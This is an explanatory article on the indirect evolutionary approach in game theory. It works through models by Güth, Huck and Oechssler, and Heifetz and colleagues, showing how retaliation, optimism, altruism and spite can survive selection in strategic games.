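# Why Biased Perceptions Survive Selection in Strategic Games: The Indirect Evolutionary Approach

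## How selection can act on preferences instead of actions

The indirect evolutionary approach is a family of models in game theory and economics in which selection acts on what agents want or believe, which in turn determines what they do. An agent chooses actions to maximize its perceived payoff, but whether its type becomes more common depends on its fitness, the payoff it actually obtains. These payoffs can differ. For example, a shopkeeper may overestimate what an extra hour of work brings in, or she may care how the shop across the road is faring. In either case, her beliefs and preferences affect her takings only through what she does and how her competitor responds.

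Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the approach in 1992, with a game in which a taste for retaliation benefits players who have it. The name comes from a 1998 paper by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt, according to Alger and Weibull's survey of the field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018). Economists have used such models to study fairness, altruism, spite, envy, concern for status and overconfidence. The results were surprising because an older argument held that competition should remove all of these.

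### The argument that competition leaves only maximizers

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) dropped the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot simply pick the most profitable action, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap. Firms are sorted after they act, by whether they make a profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. In Alchian's economy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

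Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further, arguing that firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and expanded every line of business until marginal cost equaled marginal revenue. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had worked out the mathematics of the shot. A firm's conduct might really come from habit or chance, but if it matches what a well-informed maximizer would do, the firm prospers and expands. Otherwise, it loses resources and can survive only on money from outside.

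Alchian had claimed less than this. He argued that firms survive if they make positive profits, and he complained that people confuse positive profits with maximum profits. A firm can survive without maximizing, just as the fastest runner in a race wins even if every runner loafs. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists praise it as a revival of their own tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximization.

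The indirect evolutionary case against Friedman's version does not depend on Alchian's grounds, that perfect maximizers may never appear or that selection has too little time to favour them. For instance, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, start from a population that contains every type, including undistorted maximizers, and follow it as time goes to infinity. If the maximizers still fail to take over, the reason cannot be a lack of variety or time.

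The argument runs into difficulty when other agents react to what an agent does. Friedman's other example leaves out such reactions. The leaves of a tree, he wrote, lie as if each leaf sought the most sunlight it could get "given the position of its neighbors". Alchian's petrol stations, too, stay where they are whoever is on the road. The argument holds up well where an agent's payoff depends only on its own action. Alger and Weibull note that in such decision problems, agents who maximize their actual payoff are stable against every type that behaves differently, at least if they perceive the situation without error.

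### Games, best replies and equilibrium

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defines a game of strategy as one in which each player's best course of action depends on what the other players do. Two firms selling the same good are in this position. Let firm $i$ bring a quantity $x_i$ to market and firm $j$ a quantity $x_j$, and let firm $i$ earn

$$\pi_i = x_i(12 - x_i - x_j),$$

so that every extra unit, whoever brings it, lowers the price by one.

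A best reply is the action that earns most against a particular action of the other side. Firm $i$'s best reply to $x_j$ is $(12 - x_j)/2$, so if $j$ brings 6 units, $i$ does best with 3. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else. Here, both firms bring 4 units and earn 16 each. They can reach this equilibrium by taking turns answering each other's last quantity. Starting from 6, the quantities run 3, 4.5, 3.75 and approach 4. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, suggest that this kind of adjustment may be a reason to expect equilibrium even among players who start out not knowing each other's aims. It works when a one-unit change in one firm's quantity changes the other's best reply by less than one unit, as it does here.

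Quantities in this market are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one firm brings, the less the other wants to bring. Prices are often strategic complements, since a shop can usually charge more when its rival does. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced both terms.

At the equilibrium, each firm would earn more if the other brought less. If $j$ brought only 3 units, $i$'s 4 units would earn 20 instead of 16. But $i$ cannot earn more than 16 by changing only its own quantity, because 4 is already its best reply to $j$'s 4. It would need something that changes what $j$ does.

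### Schelling on commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how a person can acquire such a thing. A buyer values a house at \$20,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe him when he says he will pay no more than \$16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits \$5,000 if he pays more than \$16,000. At a price of \$16,001 the house would cost him \$21,001, more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse to buy it. A seller who prefers \$16,000 to no sale accepts that price. The buyer gains \$4,000 and never pays the forfeit.

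The buyer gains from a bet that makes some of his own options worse, but only because the seller can see the bet. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side cannot see or understand a "needless surrender of flexibility".

The buyer in this story schemes, but the advantage does not depend on scheming. Schelling also imagined a population in which some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as binding, and everyone knows who belongs. A member's sworn price is final, while an outsider who says the same words is only bargaining. Members do better in negotiations because of a belief they happen to hold, and if people who strike better bargains also have more followers or imitators, the cult grows. Its growth may be limited, because two members who must bargain by letter can swear to incompatible prices before either hears from the other, and then there is no sale.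 Schelling's general lesson in *The Strategy of Conflict* was that being rational, and showing it, is not always an advantage in a conflict.

### When agents inherit their actions

This effect cannot arise in the basic models of ordinary evolutionary game theory, because each individual inherits an action and plays it against a randomly chosen opponent, without observing that opponent and adjusting. Fitness can still depend on the make-up of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives R. A. Fisher's example of the sex ratio. When females outnumber males, males have higher fitness, and when males outnumber females, females do, which pushes the ratio towards equal numbers.

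The standard test in this field is evolutionary stability. Suppose that everyone plays an action $x$, the resident action, until a small share $\varepsilon$ of mutants arrives who play $y$. For encounters in pairs, $x$ is evolutionarily stable if, against every $y$, residents earn more than mutants whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(x,x) + \varepsilon\,\pi(x,y) > (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(y,x) + \varepsilon\,\pi(y,y).$$

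Driving on the left meets the condition in a country where everyone does it, because a rare person who drives on the right mostly meets people driving on the left and crashes. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the condition requires that $\pi(x,x)$ be at least as large as $\pi(y,x)$. A stable action is therefore a best reply to itself. Alger and Weibull observe that a population playing such an action behaves exactly like one whose members freely maximize their own material payoff.

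This apparent vindication of Friedman in a strategic setting depends on residents being unable to adjust their actions. They inherit $x$ and keep playing it against the mutant. Since the mutant can't change what its opponent does, it can do no better than play a best reply to $x$.

Evolutionary stability is also a static test of whether an established population resists a few newcomers. Predicting where a mixed population will end up requires a rule for how the types grow. The usual rule is payoff-monotonic selection, which covers any process in which one type grows faster than another exactly when its average fitness is higher. If thrifty traders have higher average fitness than lavish ones, the thrifty type grows faster, but the rule doesn't specify by how much.

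Because the rule is so loose, "evolution" here covers more than biology. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues mention successful people who have more descendants and pass on their preferences through genes or education, and successful decision rules that other people imitate. A type can also become more important in the economy without gaining members, because its members take part in a larger share of transactions, as a growing firm does.

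### When agents inherit their preferences

The indirect approach keeps the selection process but changes what agents inherit. Each agent now has a type, $\tau$, which is its degree of some disposition. A disposition is a family of distortions of the actual payoff, and $\tau$ can be positive, negative or zero, where zero means no distortion. If the disposition is altruism, for instance, an agent adds $\tau$ times the other player's payoff to its own, so a negative $\tau$ amounts to spite. The model has four steps.

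1. Chance matches two individuals. Each perceives its payoff as $U_i = \pi_i(x_i,x_j) + B_i(x_i,x_j,\tau_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is the actual payoff and $B_i$ is the distortion, which vanishes when $\tau_i = 0$.
2. The two play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it. Each equilibrium action, $\hat{x}_i(\tau_i,\tau_j)$ or $\hat{x}_j(\tau_i,\tau_j)$, depends on both types.
3. They collect their actual payoffs, $f_i(\tau_i,\tau_j) = \pi_i(\hat{x}_i,\hat{x}_j)$. The distortion has shaped the actions but adds nothing to the takings.
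4. Types whose average $f$ is higher grow at the expense of the others, and the matching starts again.

The function $f$ defines a second game built on the first, called the types game, in which the types are the strategies and equilibrium fitness is the payoff. Selection determines which types spread, since nobody chooses their own type.

The first three steps run on a fast time scale and the last on a slow one. Sandholm (2000), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, justifies the split by noting that people can switch actions quickly, whereas the mix of preferences changes only as the population turns over. In coordination games, where an action's payoff rises with the number of people who take it, he finds that a slow drift in preferences can eliminate an equilibrium and make behaviour change suddenly. Using two time scales remains standard. In *Moral AI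 and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), for example, people settle into equilibrium on the fast scale, while the share of conditional cooperators rises or falls on the slow one.

A trust game from Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt's *From Teleology to Evolution* illustrates the steps. If the first mover refuses to trust his partner, he keeps 0.5 (the game allows other values between 0 and 1) and she gets nothing. If he trusts her, she can reward him, which gives him 1 and her 0.5, or exploit him, which gives him nothing and her 1. Her type is the regret $m$ she would feel after exploiting him, so she perceives the payoff of exploitation as $1 - m$. She exploits him if $m = 0$, but if $m = 0.8$, exploitation is worth only 0.2 to her, so she rewards him.

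Suppose the first mover can see the second mover's type. He trusts a partner with a conscience, who earns 0.5, but not a partner without one, who earns nothing. The two types do equally well as first movers, because a conscience makes no difference in that role. The conscientious type therefore has the higher average fitness whatever its share of the population. Any payoff-monotonic process increases that share, even though the type without a conscience is the one that would maximize its actual payoff at every move.

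A disposition affects fitness directly, by changing the agent's own action, and indirectly, by changing the actions of others. Once he has trusted her, her conscience lowers her payoff by 0.5, but without it he would not have trusted her. When agents inherit their actions, a rare mutant gets only the direct effect. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the mechanism in terms of agents who value outcomes differently and so play different games with different opponents. Heifetz and colleagues had already proved in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that some degree of distortion raises fitness in almost every smooth game.

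The outcome depends heavily on the first mover knowing whether his partner has a conscience. Berninghaus and colleagues keep this private and let the first mover buy only a signal that may be wrong. If nobody buys the signal, partners without a conscience do at least as well as those with one, and better whenever somebody trusts them.

The woman with a conscience knows that exploitation would bring her 1, but she dislikes it. Suppose another woman feels no regret but wrongly believes that exploiters always get caught and pay a fine of 0.8. Her perceived payoffs are the same as those of the woman with a conscience. If the first mover can see what she believes, he trusts her too, and she also earns 0.5. The term $B_i$ can stand for a taste or an error, and Heifetz and colleagues apply one method to both altruism and optimism in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*. A process that responds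 only to actual payoffs affects both women equally. This raises the question of whether selection for payoff produces agents who see their payoffs correctly.

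## Güth and Yaari's first model: a taste for retaliation that pays

Güth and Yaari's 1992 model concerns a taste for retaliation in ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who turns down a small offer gives up money for the satisfaction of refusing. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, restates the finding that responders with this taste earn more than opportunists as long as players can see one another's types. Noeske adds that nobody in the model gets satisfaction from making a fair offer, so the taste is only for retaliation.

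### Why a visible retaliator earns more

A simpler game shows the mechanism. The first mover can share, which gives both players 2, or grab. After a grab, the second mover can yield, which gives the first mover 3 and her 1, or retaliate, which gives both nothing. Her type is the satisfaction $m$ she gets from retaliating. She perceives yielding as worth 1 and retaliation as worth $m$, so she retaliates if $m$ is greater than 1.

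If the first mover can see $m$, he shares with a retaliator, because grabbing would bring him nothing, and she earns 2. He grabs from a payoff maximizer, who earns 1. Like the conscience in the trust game, the taste for retaliation makes no difference when a player moves first, so retaliators take over, whatever their initial share.

Selection does not determine how strong the taste will be. A woman with $m = 0.5$ would like to hit back but still yields, so she earns 1, just as a maximizer does. Women with $m = 1.1$ and $m = 50$ both earn 2. Any taste for retaliation survives if it outweighs the 1 she loses by retaliating.

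Here too, a mistaken belief can have the same effect as a taste for retaliation. A second mover who wrongly believes that she will lose another 1.5 later if she yields would retaliate, and a first mover who knows this shares with her. She then never has to choose between yielding and retaliating, so nothing in her experience contradicts the belief.

The spread of retaliators does not raise the population's average payoff. A player who moves first half the time averages 2 among retaliators and 2 among maximizers, where he gets 3 in one role and 1 in the other. If a successful grab were worth 3.5, retaliators would still spread, even though the average would fall from 2.25 to 2. Herold (2003), in *Carrot or Stick?*, makes this point about a more general version of the game: the threat of punishment can enforce cooperation even where cooperation is inefficient.

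### When the first mover cannot see types

Now suppose the first mover knows only the share $q$ of retaliators in a large population. Grabbing earns him 3 against a maximizer and nothing against a retaliator, so his expected payoff is $3(1-q)$. If $q$ is below one third, this is more than the 2 he gets from sharing.

| What the first mover knows | What he does | Retaliator earns | Maximizer earns |
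|---|---|---|---|
| The second mover's type | Shares with retaliators, grabs from maximizers | 2 | 1 |
| Fewer than one third are retaliators | Grabs | 0 | 1 |
| More than one third are retaliators | Shares | 2 | 2 |

A few retaliators who arrive among maximizers therefore die out. If retaliators make up more than one third of the population, nobody grabs. Selection between the types then stops, because first movers can't tell them apart and maximizers are as safe as retaliators.

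Even an established population of retaliators is fragile under these conditions. If first movers grab by mistake in one encounter out of 100, a retaliator earns 1.98 on average and a maximizer 1.99. The share of retaliators therefore falls, and once it reaches one third, first movers grab on purpose and the remaining retaliators disappear.

Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asked why it may be rational to answer harm with harm when the damage is already done. He answered that mutants with an incentive to reciprocate have more reproductive success. He analysed the game both with complete information, where players know one another's incentives, and with incomplete information. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) traces the name "indirect evolutionary approach" to this paper, while Alger and Weibull date the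 name three years later. According to lecture slides by Oechssler (2018), *Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, Güth showed that it is enough for players to observe preferences some of the time.

The retaliation game suggests how much is enough. Let the first mover recognize the second mover's type in a fraction $v$ of encounters.

- **Retaliators above one third:** A retaliator always earns 2, while a maximizer earns 1 when recognized and 2 otherwise, or $2 - v$ on average. Any recognition at all favours retaliators. Recognition in two encounters out of 100 is enough to offset the mistakes described above.
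- **Retaliators below one third:** A retaliator earns 2 when recognized and nothing otherwise, or $2v$ on average, against 1 for a maximizer. Retaliators now need recognition in more than half of their encounters.

Occasional recognition can thus protect a taste that is already common, but a rare one needs much more of it to get started.

### Rejecting unfair offers among strangers

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubted that players can usually recognize each other's types, particularly since every responder would like to pass for a vengeful one. They kept types hidden and found a different advantage, which depends on small numbers.

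In their game, two players divide a resource of 2. The proposer offers either half of it or a small amount $\varepsilon$. Vengeful responders reject $\varepsilon$, while selfish ones accept either offer. Each member of a population of $N$ plays every other member twice, once in each role. Play is anonymous, and players know only how many of each type there are.

Since nobody plays against themselves, a vengeful proposer faces one vengeful responder fewer than a selfish proposer does. While everyone makes low offers, she therefore gets one extra acceptance, worth $2 - \varepsilon$. As a responder she gives up $\varepsilon$ in each of her $N - 1$ games. She does better than a selfish player if

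$$2 - \varepsilon > \varepsilon(N-1), \quad \text{or} \quad N < \frac{2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the low offer is 0.1 and one member of a group of eleven is vengeful. As proposer she earns 1.9 from each of the ten others, 19 in all, and as responder she earns nothing. Each selfish member earns 1.9 from only nine others, because the vengeful member rejects the tenth offer, and collects ten offers of 0.1, for a total of 18.1. If the vengeful member had accepted every offer, all eleven would have earned 20. Her taste for retaliation lowers her own payoff by 1 and each other member's by 1.9, so selection favors her because it depends on relative payoffs.

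So the taste initially spreads without changing anybody's offer, and offers change later as the number of vengeful players grows. Once six of the eleven are vengeful, every proposer finds the equal split more profitable, everyone earns 20 again, and selection stops. Huck and Oechssler prove that if $N$ is below $2/\varepsilon$, every process in which better-paid types grow faster leads to fair offers. In larger populations the outcome depends on the initial mix, as it does in the retaliation game.

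They then extend the result to populations of any size by dividing them into groups that split when they reach a maximum size. Occasional mutations change a player's type or group. If the maximum group size is below $2/\varepsilon$, fair offers prevail almost all the time as mutations become rare. This is because one vengeful mutant is enough to start a selfish group moving toward fair offers, but turning a fair group selfish takes at least two mutations. If the maximum is larger, selfish groups can persist alongside fair ones.

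The limit on group size is strict. The model can explain why responders reject a tenth of the resource only if groups have fewer than ten members, and a quarter only if they have fewer than four. It therefore accounts for the rejection of token offers more easily than for the rejection of moderately low ones. Yet in the experiments that Huck and Oechssler wanted to explain, responders rejected more than half of all offers below a quarter. The model also requires players to know the make-up of their group, which Huck and Oechssler call a demanding assumption.

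The result reverses if players inherit actions instead of preferences. In a population where everyone offers half and rejects anything less, mutants who accept any offer do just as well, because they never receive a low one. Once enough of them have accumulated by chance, mutants who make low offers can spread too. To return to fair offers, the population needs one mutant who rejects low offers and later another who makes fair ones. With inherited preferences, the second mutant is unnecessary, because proposers choose to offer half once enough responders would refuse less.

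### A threat that nobody carries out

When the first mover shares because he fears retaliation, the second mover never retaliates. Game theorists say that such an action lies off the equilibrium path, meaning that it is part of a player's plan but the occasion for it doesn't arise while everyone plays the equilibrium. Schelling's house buyer likewise never pays his forfeit. So a visible retaliator keeps the whole gain from her taste and loses nothing by having it.

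In the trust game, a conscience lowers material payoffs more than a taste for retaliation does, because a partner with a conscience gives up the gains from exploitation every time they are trusted. The difference matters most when types are hidden. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000), first movers who don't know their partner's type trust only if the share of trustworthy partners exceeds a threshold. Selection therefore works against a conscience when it is common, whereas a taste for retaliation is selected against when rare.

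Herold studied both tastes in one model. Players are randomly sorted into groups and reshuffled after a while, and each knows how many of each type are in the group but not which type their partner is. One second mover's type can therefore change what first movers do. Suppose a group playing the retaliation game has 20 second movers. If six are retaliators, first movers expect 2.1 from grabbing, so they grab. A seventh retaliator lowers this to 1.95, so they share, and the seventh retaliator earns 2, whereas a maximizer in her place would earn 1.

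Whether this advantage outweighs the payoff lost by retaliating in other groups depends on how common retaliators are. Herold proves that players willing to punish either take over the whole population or vanish. Players willing to reward cooperation can always invade a selfish population if the gain from cooperation exceeds what they give up to reward it, but they usually end up coexisting with selfish players. They can also help punishers reach the share of the population at which they take over, because first movers who hope for a reward cooperate more often, so punishers have to punish less often. Rare mistakes let in a few selfish players, but punishers remain the large majority, so mistakes do less damage here than in a single large population.

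A taste for retaliation also has an advantage over a taste for equality. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, had players face either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, in which the responder must accept whatever the proposer decides. Players knew one another's preferences and carried the same ones into both games. A strong concern for reciprocity evolved, but little concern for equality as such. This is because a dictator who cares about equality gives money away for nothing in return, while one who cares only about reciprocity keeps everything, having no kind or unkind treatment to repay.

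In the retaliation game, a taste for retaliation has no effect until it is strong enough to make the second mover retaliate, at which point it secures the full gain. The later smooth models have no such threshold because actions vary continuously, so even a slight distortion changes what an agent does in ordinary play. The distortion helps only if the agent gains more from the resulting small shifts in opponents' behaviour than it loses by changing its own action.

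## A worked case: optimists replace realists

Optimism is a distortion that can work by degrees. In the main example of *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues have two players each choose an action such as an effort, an investment or a quantity to sell. Player $i$ actually earns

$$\pi_i = (a - b x_j - x_i)\,x_i.$$

Suppose the players are two bakers who sell different kinds of bread. Each loaf baker $i$ brings to market lowers her price by 1, and each loaf her rival brings lowers it by $b$. The quantity game in the first section had this form, with $a = 12$ and $b = 1$. Here $a$ is positive and $b$ is between −1 and 1. When $b$ is positive, the quantities are strategic substitutes. When $b$ is negative, they are strategic complements and the rival's sales raise her price, as they might if he sold jam instead of bread. When $b$ is zero, neither baker affects the other.

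A baker of type $\tau$ believes that the price starts from $a + \tau$ instead of $a$. Whatever her rival does, an optimist ($\tau > 0$) overestimates the return to her own action, a pessimist ($\tau < 0$) underestimates it, and a realist ($\tau = 0$) estimates it correctly. A baker with $\tau = 5$, for example, expects each loaf to sell for 5 more than it will. Baker $i$'s perceived payoff is therefore $\pi_i + \tau_i x_i$.

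### Equilibrium between two types

A baker maximizes her perceived payoff by choosing

$$x_i = \frac{a + \tau_i - b x_j}{2}.$$

An extra unit of optimism makes her bake half a loaf more against a given $x_j$, and an extra loaf from her rival changes her output by $-b/2$. Solving the two best replies together gives the equilibrium

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{2(a+\tau_i) - b(a+\tau_j)}{4-b^2}.$$

Let $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$. Two realists each bring 40 loaves, sell them at a price of 40 and earn 1,600. If baker $i$ becomes optimistic by one unit, she brings 0.53 more loaves and her rival brings 0.13 fewer.

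Her fitness follows from the true price. At the quantity she chooses, the price she expects is equal to $\hat{x}_i$, and the true price is lower by $\tau_i$. Hence

$$f(\tau_i,\tau_j) = \hat{x}_i(\hat{x}_i - \tau_i).$$

Against a realist, this comes to about $1600 + 2.67\tau - 0.249\tau^2$. The middle term is her gain from the rival cutting back, which grows in proportion to her optimism. The last term is mainly the cost of baking too much. It grows with the square of her optimism, so it is tiny when she is slightly optimistic but outweighs the gain when she is very optimistic.

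The optimist's payoff peaks at $\tau \approx 5.36$, where she brings 42.9 loaves and earns about 1,607, which is 7 more than if both sellers were realists. Her realist rival brings 39.3 loaves and earns about 1,543, a loss of 57. Beyond $\tau \approx 10.7$, she earns less than a realist would in her place, and at $\tau = 20$ she earns 1,554.

### Why an error works as well as a commitment

Suppose that baker $i$ is a realist who can commit to a quantity before her rival chooses his. If she bakes $x_i$ loaves, he responds by baking $(100 - 0.5x_i)/2$, so she earns $(75 - 0.875x_i)x_i$. She does best with 42.9 loaves and earns 1,607, the same amount the best optimist earned without moving first.

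The two cases match because in a Nash equilibrium each player treats the other's action as given. A realist therefore leaves out of her calculation that an extra loaf of hers would make her rival cut back by $b/2$. This would raise her price by $b \times b/2$ on each of her $x_i$ loaves, a return of $(b^2/2)x_i$. An optimist also leaves this out, but she adds an imaginary return of $\tau_i$ to every loaf. Her fitness is highest when the imaginary return equals the omitted one:

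$$\tau_i = \frac{b^2}{2}\,\hat{x}_i.$$

With 42.9 loaves and $b = 0.5$, this is 5.36. She does not need to make a bet, as Schelling's house buyer does, but her rival has to know, or learn from her behavior, that she will bring the larger quantity.

### When everyone is optimistic

As optimists spread, they increasingly meet one another. Two bakers of the same type each bring $(a+\tau)/(2+b)$ loaves. Substituting this into the condition above gives the type that is the best reply to itself:

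$$\tau^* = \frac{b^2 a}{4 + 2b - b^2}.$$

For $a = 100$, $\tau^*$ is about 5.26 when $b = 0.5$ and about 9.09 when $b = -0.5$. For each value of $b$, the table shows what a realist and a baker of type $\tau^*$ earn against each kind of opponent.

| | Against a realist | Against an optimist of type $\tau^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Realist, $b = 0.5$ | 1,600 | 1,544 |
| Optimist, $b = 0.5$ | 1,607 | 1,551 |
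| Realist, $b = -0.5$ | 4,444 | 4,608 |
| Optimist, $b = -0.5$ | 4,464 | 4,628 |

When $b = 0.5$, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The optimist earns more than the realist against either opponent, yet a population of optimists averages 1,551, compared with 1,600 for a population of realists. Two bakers would maximize their joint earnings by bringing 33.3 loaves each, and each would earn 1,667. Realists already bring more than that, at 40 loaves each, and optimists bring 42.1, which lowers their earnings further.

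When $b = -0.5$, optimism raises everyone's payoff. The joint optimum is now 100 units each. Realists bring only 66.7 because they disregard the benefit to the other side, and optimists bring 72.7, which is closer to the optimum.

Optimism helps the individual in both cases because the sign of $b$ determines both how her rival responds to her larger quantity and which response benefits her. He does less when $b$ is positive and more when $b$ is negative, and she gains either way. The omitted return therefore depends on $b^2$. It disappears only when $b = 0$, and then $\tau^*$ is also zero.

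A negative $b$ can also describe competition between sellers of similar goods. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1998) uses the same payoff function with a different sign convention. *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of that article by 鵜野, explains that the function gives the profits of two firms with no production costs, whether they compete in quantities or in prices. When the actions are prices, $b$ is negative because a higher price at one shop sends customers to the other. An optimist overestimates demand and charges more, so her rival can charge more too. Both shops profit, but their customers, whom the model leaves out, pay the higher prices.

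In mixed pairs with $b = -0.5$, the optimist earns 4,464 and the realist earns 4,608. Optimists still spread because selection depends on each type's average payoff over all its encounters. An optimist earns about 20 more than a realist would against the same opponent, whichever type that opponent is.

### Why every starting mixture ends at the same type

The condition for $\tau^*$ shows only that a population already at $\tau^*$ would resist newcomers. Heifetz and colleagues also use the types game that $f$ defines to prove that selection leads to $\tau^*$ from any starting mixture that contains the whole range of types.

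With $b = 0.5$ again and types ranging from −50 to 50, the best type against an opponent of type $\tau_j$ is about $5.36 - 0.018\tau_j$. This is 4.46 against the most optimistic opponent and 6.25 against the most pessimistic. Fitness falls steadily on either side of the best type, so a baker of type 4.46 earns more than any less optimistic baker, including a realist, against every possible opponent.

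Game theorists call a strategy strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more than it does against every opponent. Here, type 4.46 dominates all lower types and type 6.25 dominates all higher ones. The elimination can then continue:

1. The first round leaves only types between 4.46 and 6.25.
2. Against opponents in that range, the best type lies between 5.25 and 5.28, so the second round removes everything outside this narrower band.
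3. The third round leaves types between 5.2629 and 5.2635, and further rounds close in on $\tau^*$.

Selection carries out these rounds without any calculation by the bakers. Type 4.46 always has higher average fitness than type 0, the realists, so it grows faster under any payoff-monotonic process, and the ratio of realists to bakers of type 4.46 keeps shrinking. Types that survive the first round may at first benefit from meeting the types removed in that round, but these meetings have little effect on average fitness once the removed types are rare. The types due for removal in the second round then earn less than some competing type by a margin that does not shrink to zero, so their share also falls towards zero. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

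Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed in 1992 that selection eliminates such strategies in games with finitely many of them. Heifetz and colleagues extend the result to a continuum. Every individual type may then have a share of zero, so they track small neighbourhoods of types instead. Convergence means that the share of the population in any band around $\tau^*$, however narrow, approaches one, and realists become extinct only in the limit.

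### What the proof assumes

Each pair of types must have exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, in which players do not randomize. Otherwise, the pair's fitness would depend on which equilibrium it played, and a change in type could raise fitness in one equilibrium and lower it in another. The equilibrium is unique if each player's perceived payoff is strictly concave in her own action, so that it has a single peak, and her best reply changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of any change in her opponent's action. In the bakers' game, the best reply changes by at most half as much as the opponent's action.

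The repeated removal of dominated types must also leave just one type. This holds if fitness is strictly concave in an agent's own type and the best type changes by less than the opponent's type does. In the example, the best type changes by less than a fiftieth as much as the opponent's. A weaker prediction holds for types games with strategic complements, where a more extreme opponent makes a more extreme type more attractive. In these games, selection removes every type below the lowest equilibrium of the types game or above the highest. If the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, a single type survives.

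The initial population must contain the full range of types, because a type that is absent cannot spread. Suppose it contains only realists and optimists of type 20. Realists earn more than these optimists against both realists (1,600 versus 1,554) and optimists (1,394 versus 1,344), so they take over. In the full model, moderate optimists displace realists, but extreme optimists would not. Selection must also follow a growth rule that is bounded and doesn't jump when the mixture of types changes slightly.

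The equilibrium requires opponents to know each other's types or have time to adjust to each other's actions. If they never observe types and must rely on the population average, the surviving bias is zero. If some encounters involve no strategic interaction ($b = 0$), the surviving bias is smaller but still positive.

Finally, a baker's belief does not change with experience. A baker of type $\tau^*$ who meets another expects to earn about 1,773 each time but receives 1,551. She therefore sees repeated evidence against her belief, unlike the mistaken retaliator in the previous section, who never saw any. Heifetz and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence, and conclude that there is no reason to expect people to learn to update their beliefs correctly over time. The model supports part of this. It shows that an agent who kept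 the right error would outperform one who corrected it, but it assumes, without explaining how, that agents can keep an error.

### Altruism and spite in the same game

Now let every baker judge the market correctly but care about her rival's income. She maximizes $\pi_i + s_i\pi_j$, where $s_i$ is her type, from −1 to 1. She is altruistic if $s_i$ is positive and spiteful if it is negative. Her best reply becomes

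$$x_i = \frac{a - b(1+s_i)x_j}{2}.$$

When $b$ is positive, spite makes her bring more loaves, because each one lowers her rival's price. When $b$ is negative, altruism makes her bring more, because each one raises it. Either way, the trait that spreads is the one that increases her own quantity. The type that is the best reply to itself is

$$s^* = -\frac{b}{2+b}.$$

Heifetz and colleagues prove convergence to $s^*$ when $b$ is between −1/2 and 0 or between 0 and 2/5. The optimism example uses $b = 0.5$, which is outside these ranges. In that case, $s^* = -0.2$ is evolutionarily stable, but their theorem does not establish that every starting population reaches it.

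For $b = 0.25$, the population converges to mild spite, $s^* = -1/9$. This time, undistorted bakers survive the first round of elimination, because no type does better against a baker with $s = -1$. She wants only to outdo her rival, and by the formula above she brings 50 loaves whatever he does, so his type cannot change her action. The first round removes all altruists and all types below about −0.30, including hers. Every remaining opponent reacts to a rival's type, so the second round eliminates the undistorted bakers.

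For $b = -0.25$, the survivors are altruists with $s^* = 1/7$. A selfish baker who joins them earns about 3,280, more than the 3,266 earned by the altruist she meets. But altruists who meet one another earn 3,281 each, so the selfish type cannot spread. This small difference arises for the same reason as the optimist's advantage. The selfish baker does less, so her partner does less too, which lowers her earnings when $b$ is negative.

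Bester and Güth had reached the same level of altruism for negative $b$ using the static test of evolutionary stability. For positive $b$, they found that only selfishness was stable. The apparent, partial support this gives to payoff maximization depends on which types they allowed. As 鵜野 explains, they restricted the weight on the other player's payoff to between 0 and 1, following Francis Edgeworth's "coefficient of effective sympathy" from 1881, so selfishness was the lowest value available.

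Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, a comment under the same main title, allowed negative weights. According to Heifetz and colleagues, he found that $-b/(2+b)$ was then the unique stable weight for positive $b$ as well, so spite replaces selfishness. Alex Possajennikov extended the result to more values of $b$. In his discussion paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (1999), he adds that whether actions are substitutes or complements depends partly on the preferences that evolve. This can happen because the slope of the best reply above depends on $s_i$ and would change sign if $s_i$ fell below −1.

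Dufwenberg and Güth (2000), in *Why do you hate me?*, find that spite may survive in small populations or in markets with strategic substitutes, but that evolution eliminates it where selfishness helps efficiency.

In the bakers' market, the outcome depends on which trait can vary. With $b = 0.25$, a population that varies only in its beliefs about demand ends up slightly optimistic, with $\tau^* \approx 1.4$. A population that varies only in its concern for others ends up slightly spiteful, with accurate beliefs about demand. Selfish realists bring 44.44 loaves each. The optimists bring 45.07 and the spiteful bakers 45.00, so these two populations are hard to tell apart by counting loaves alone.

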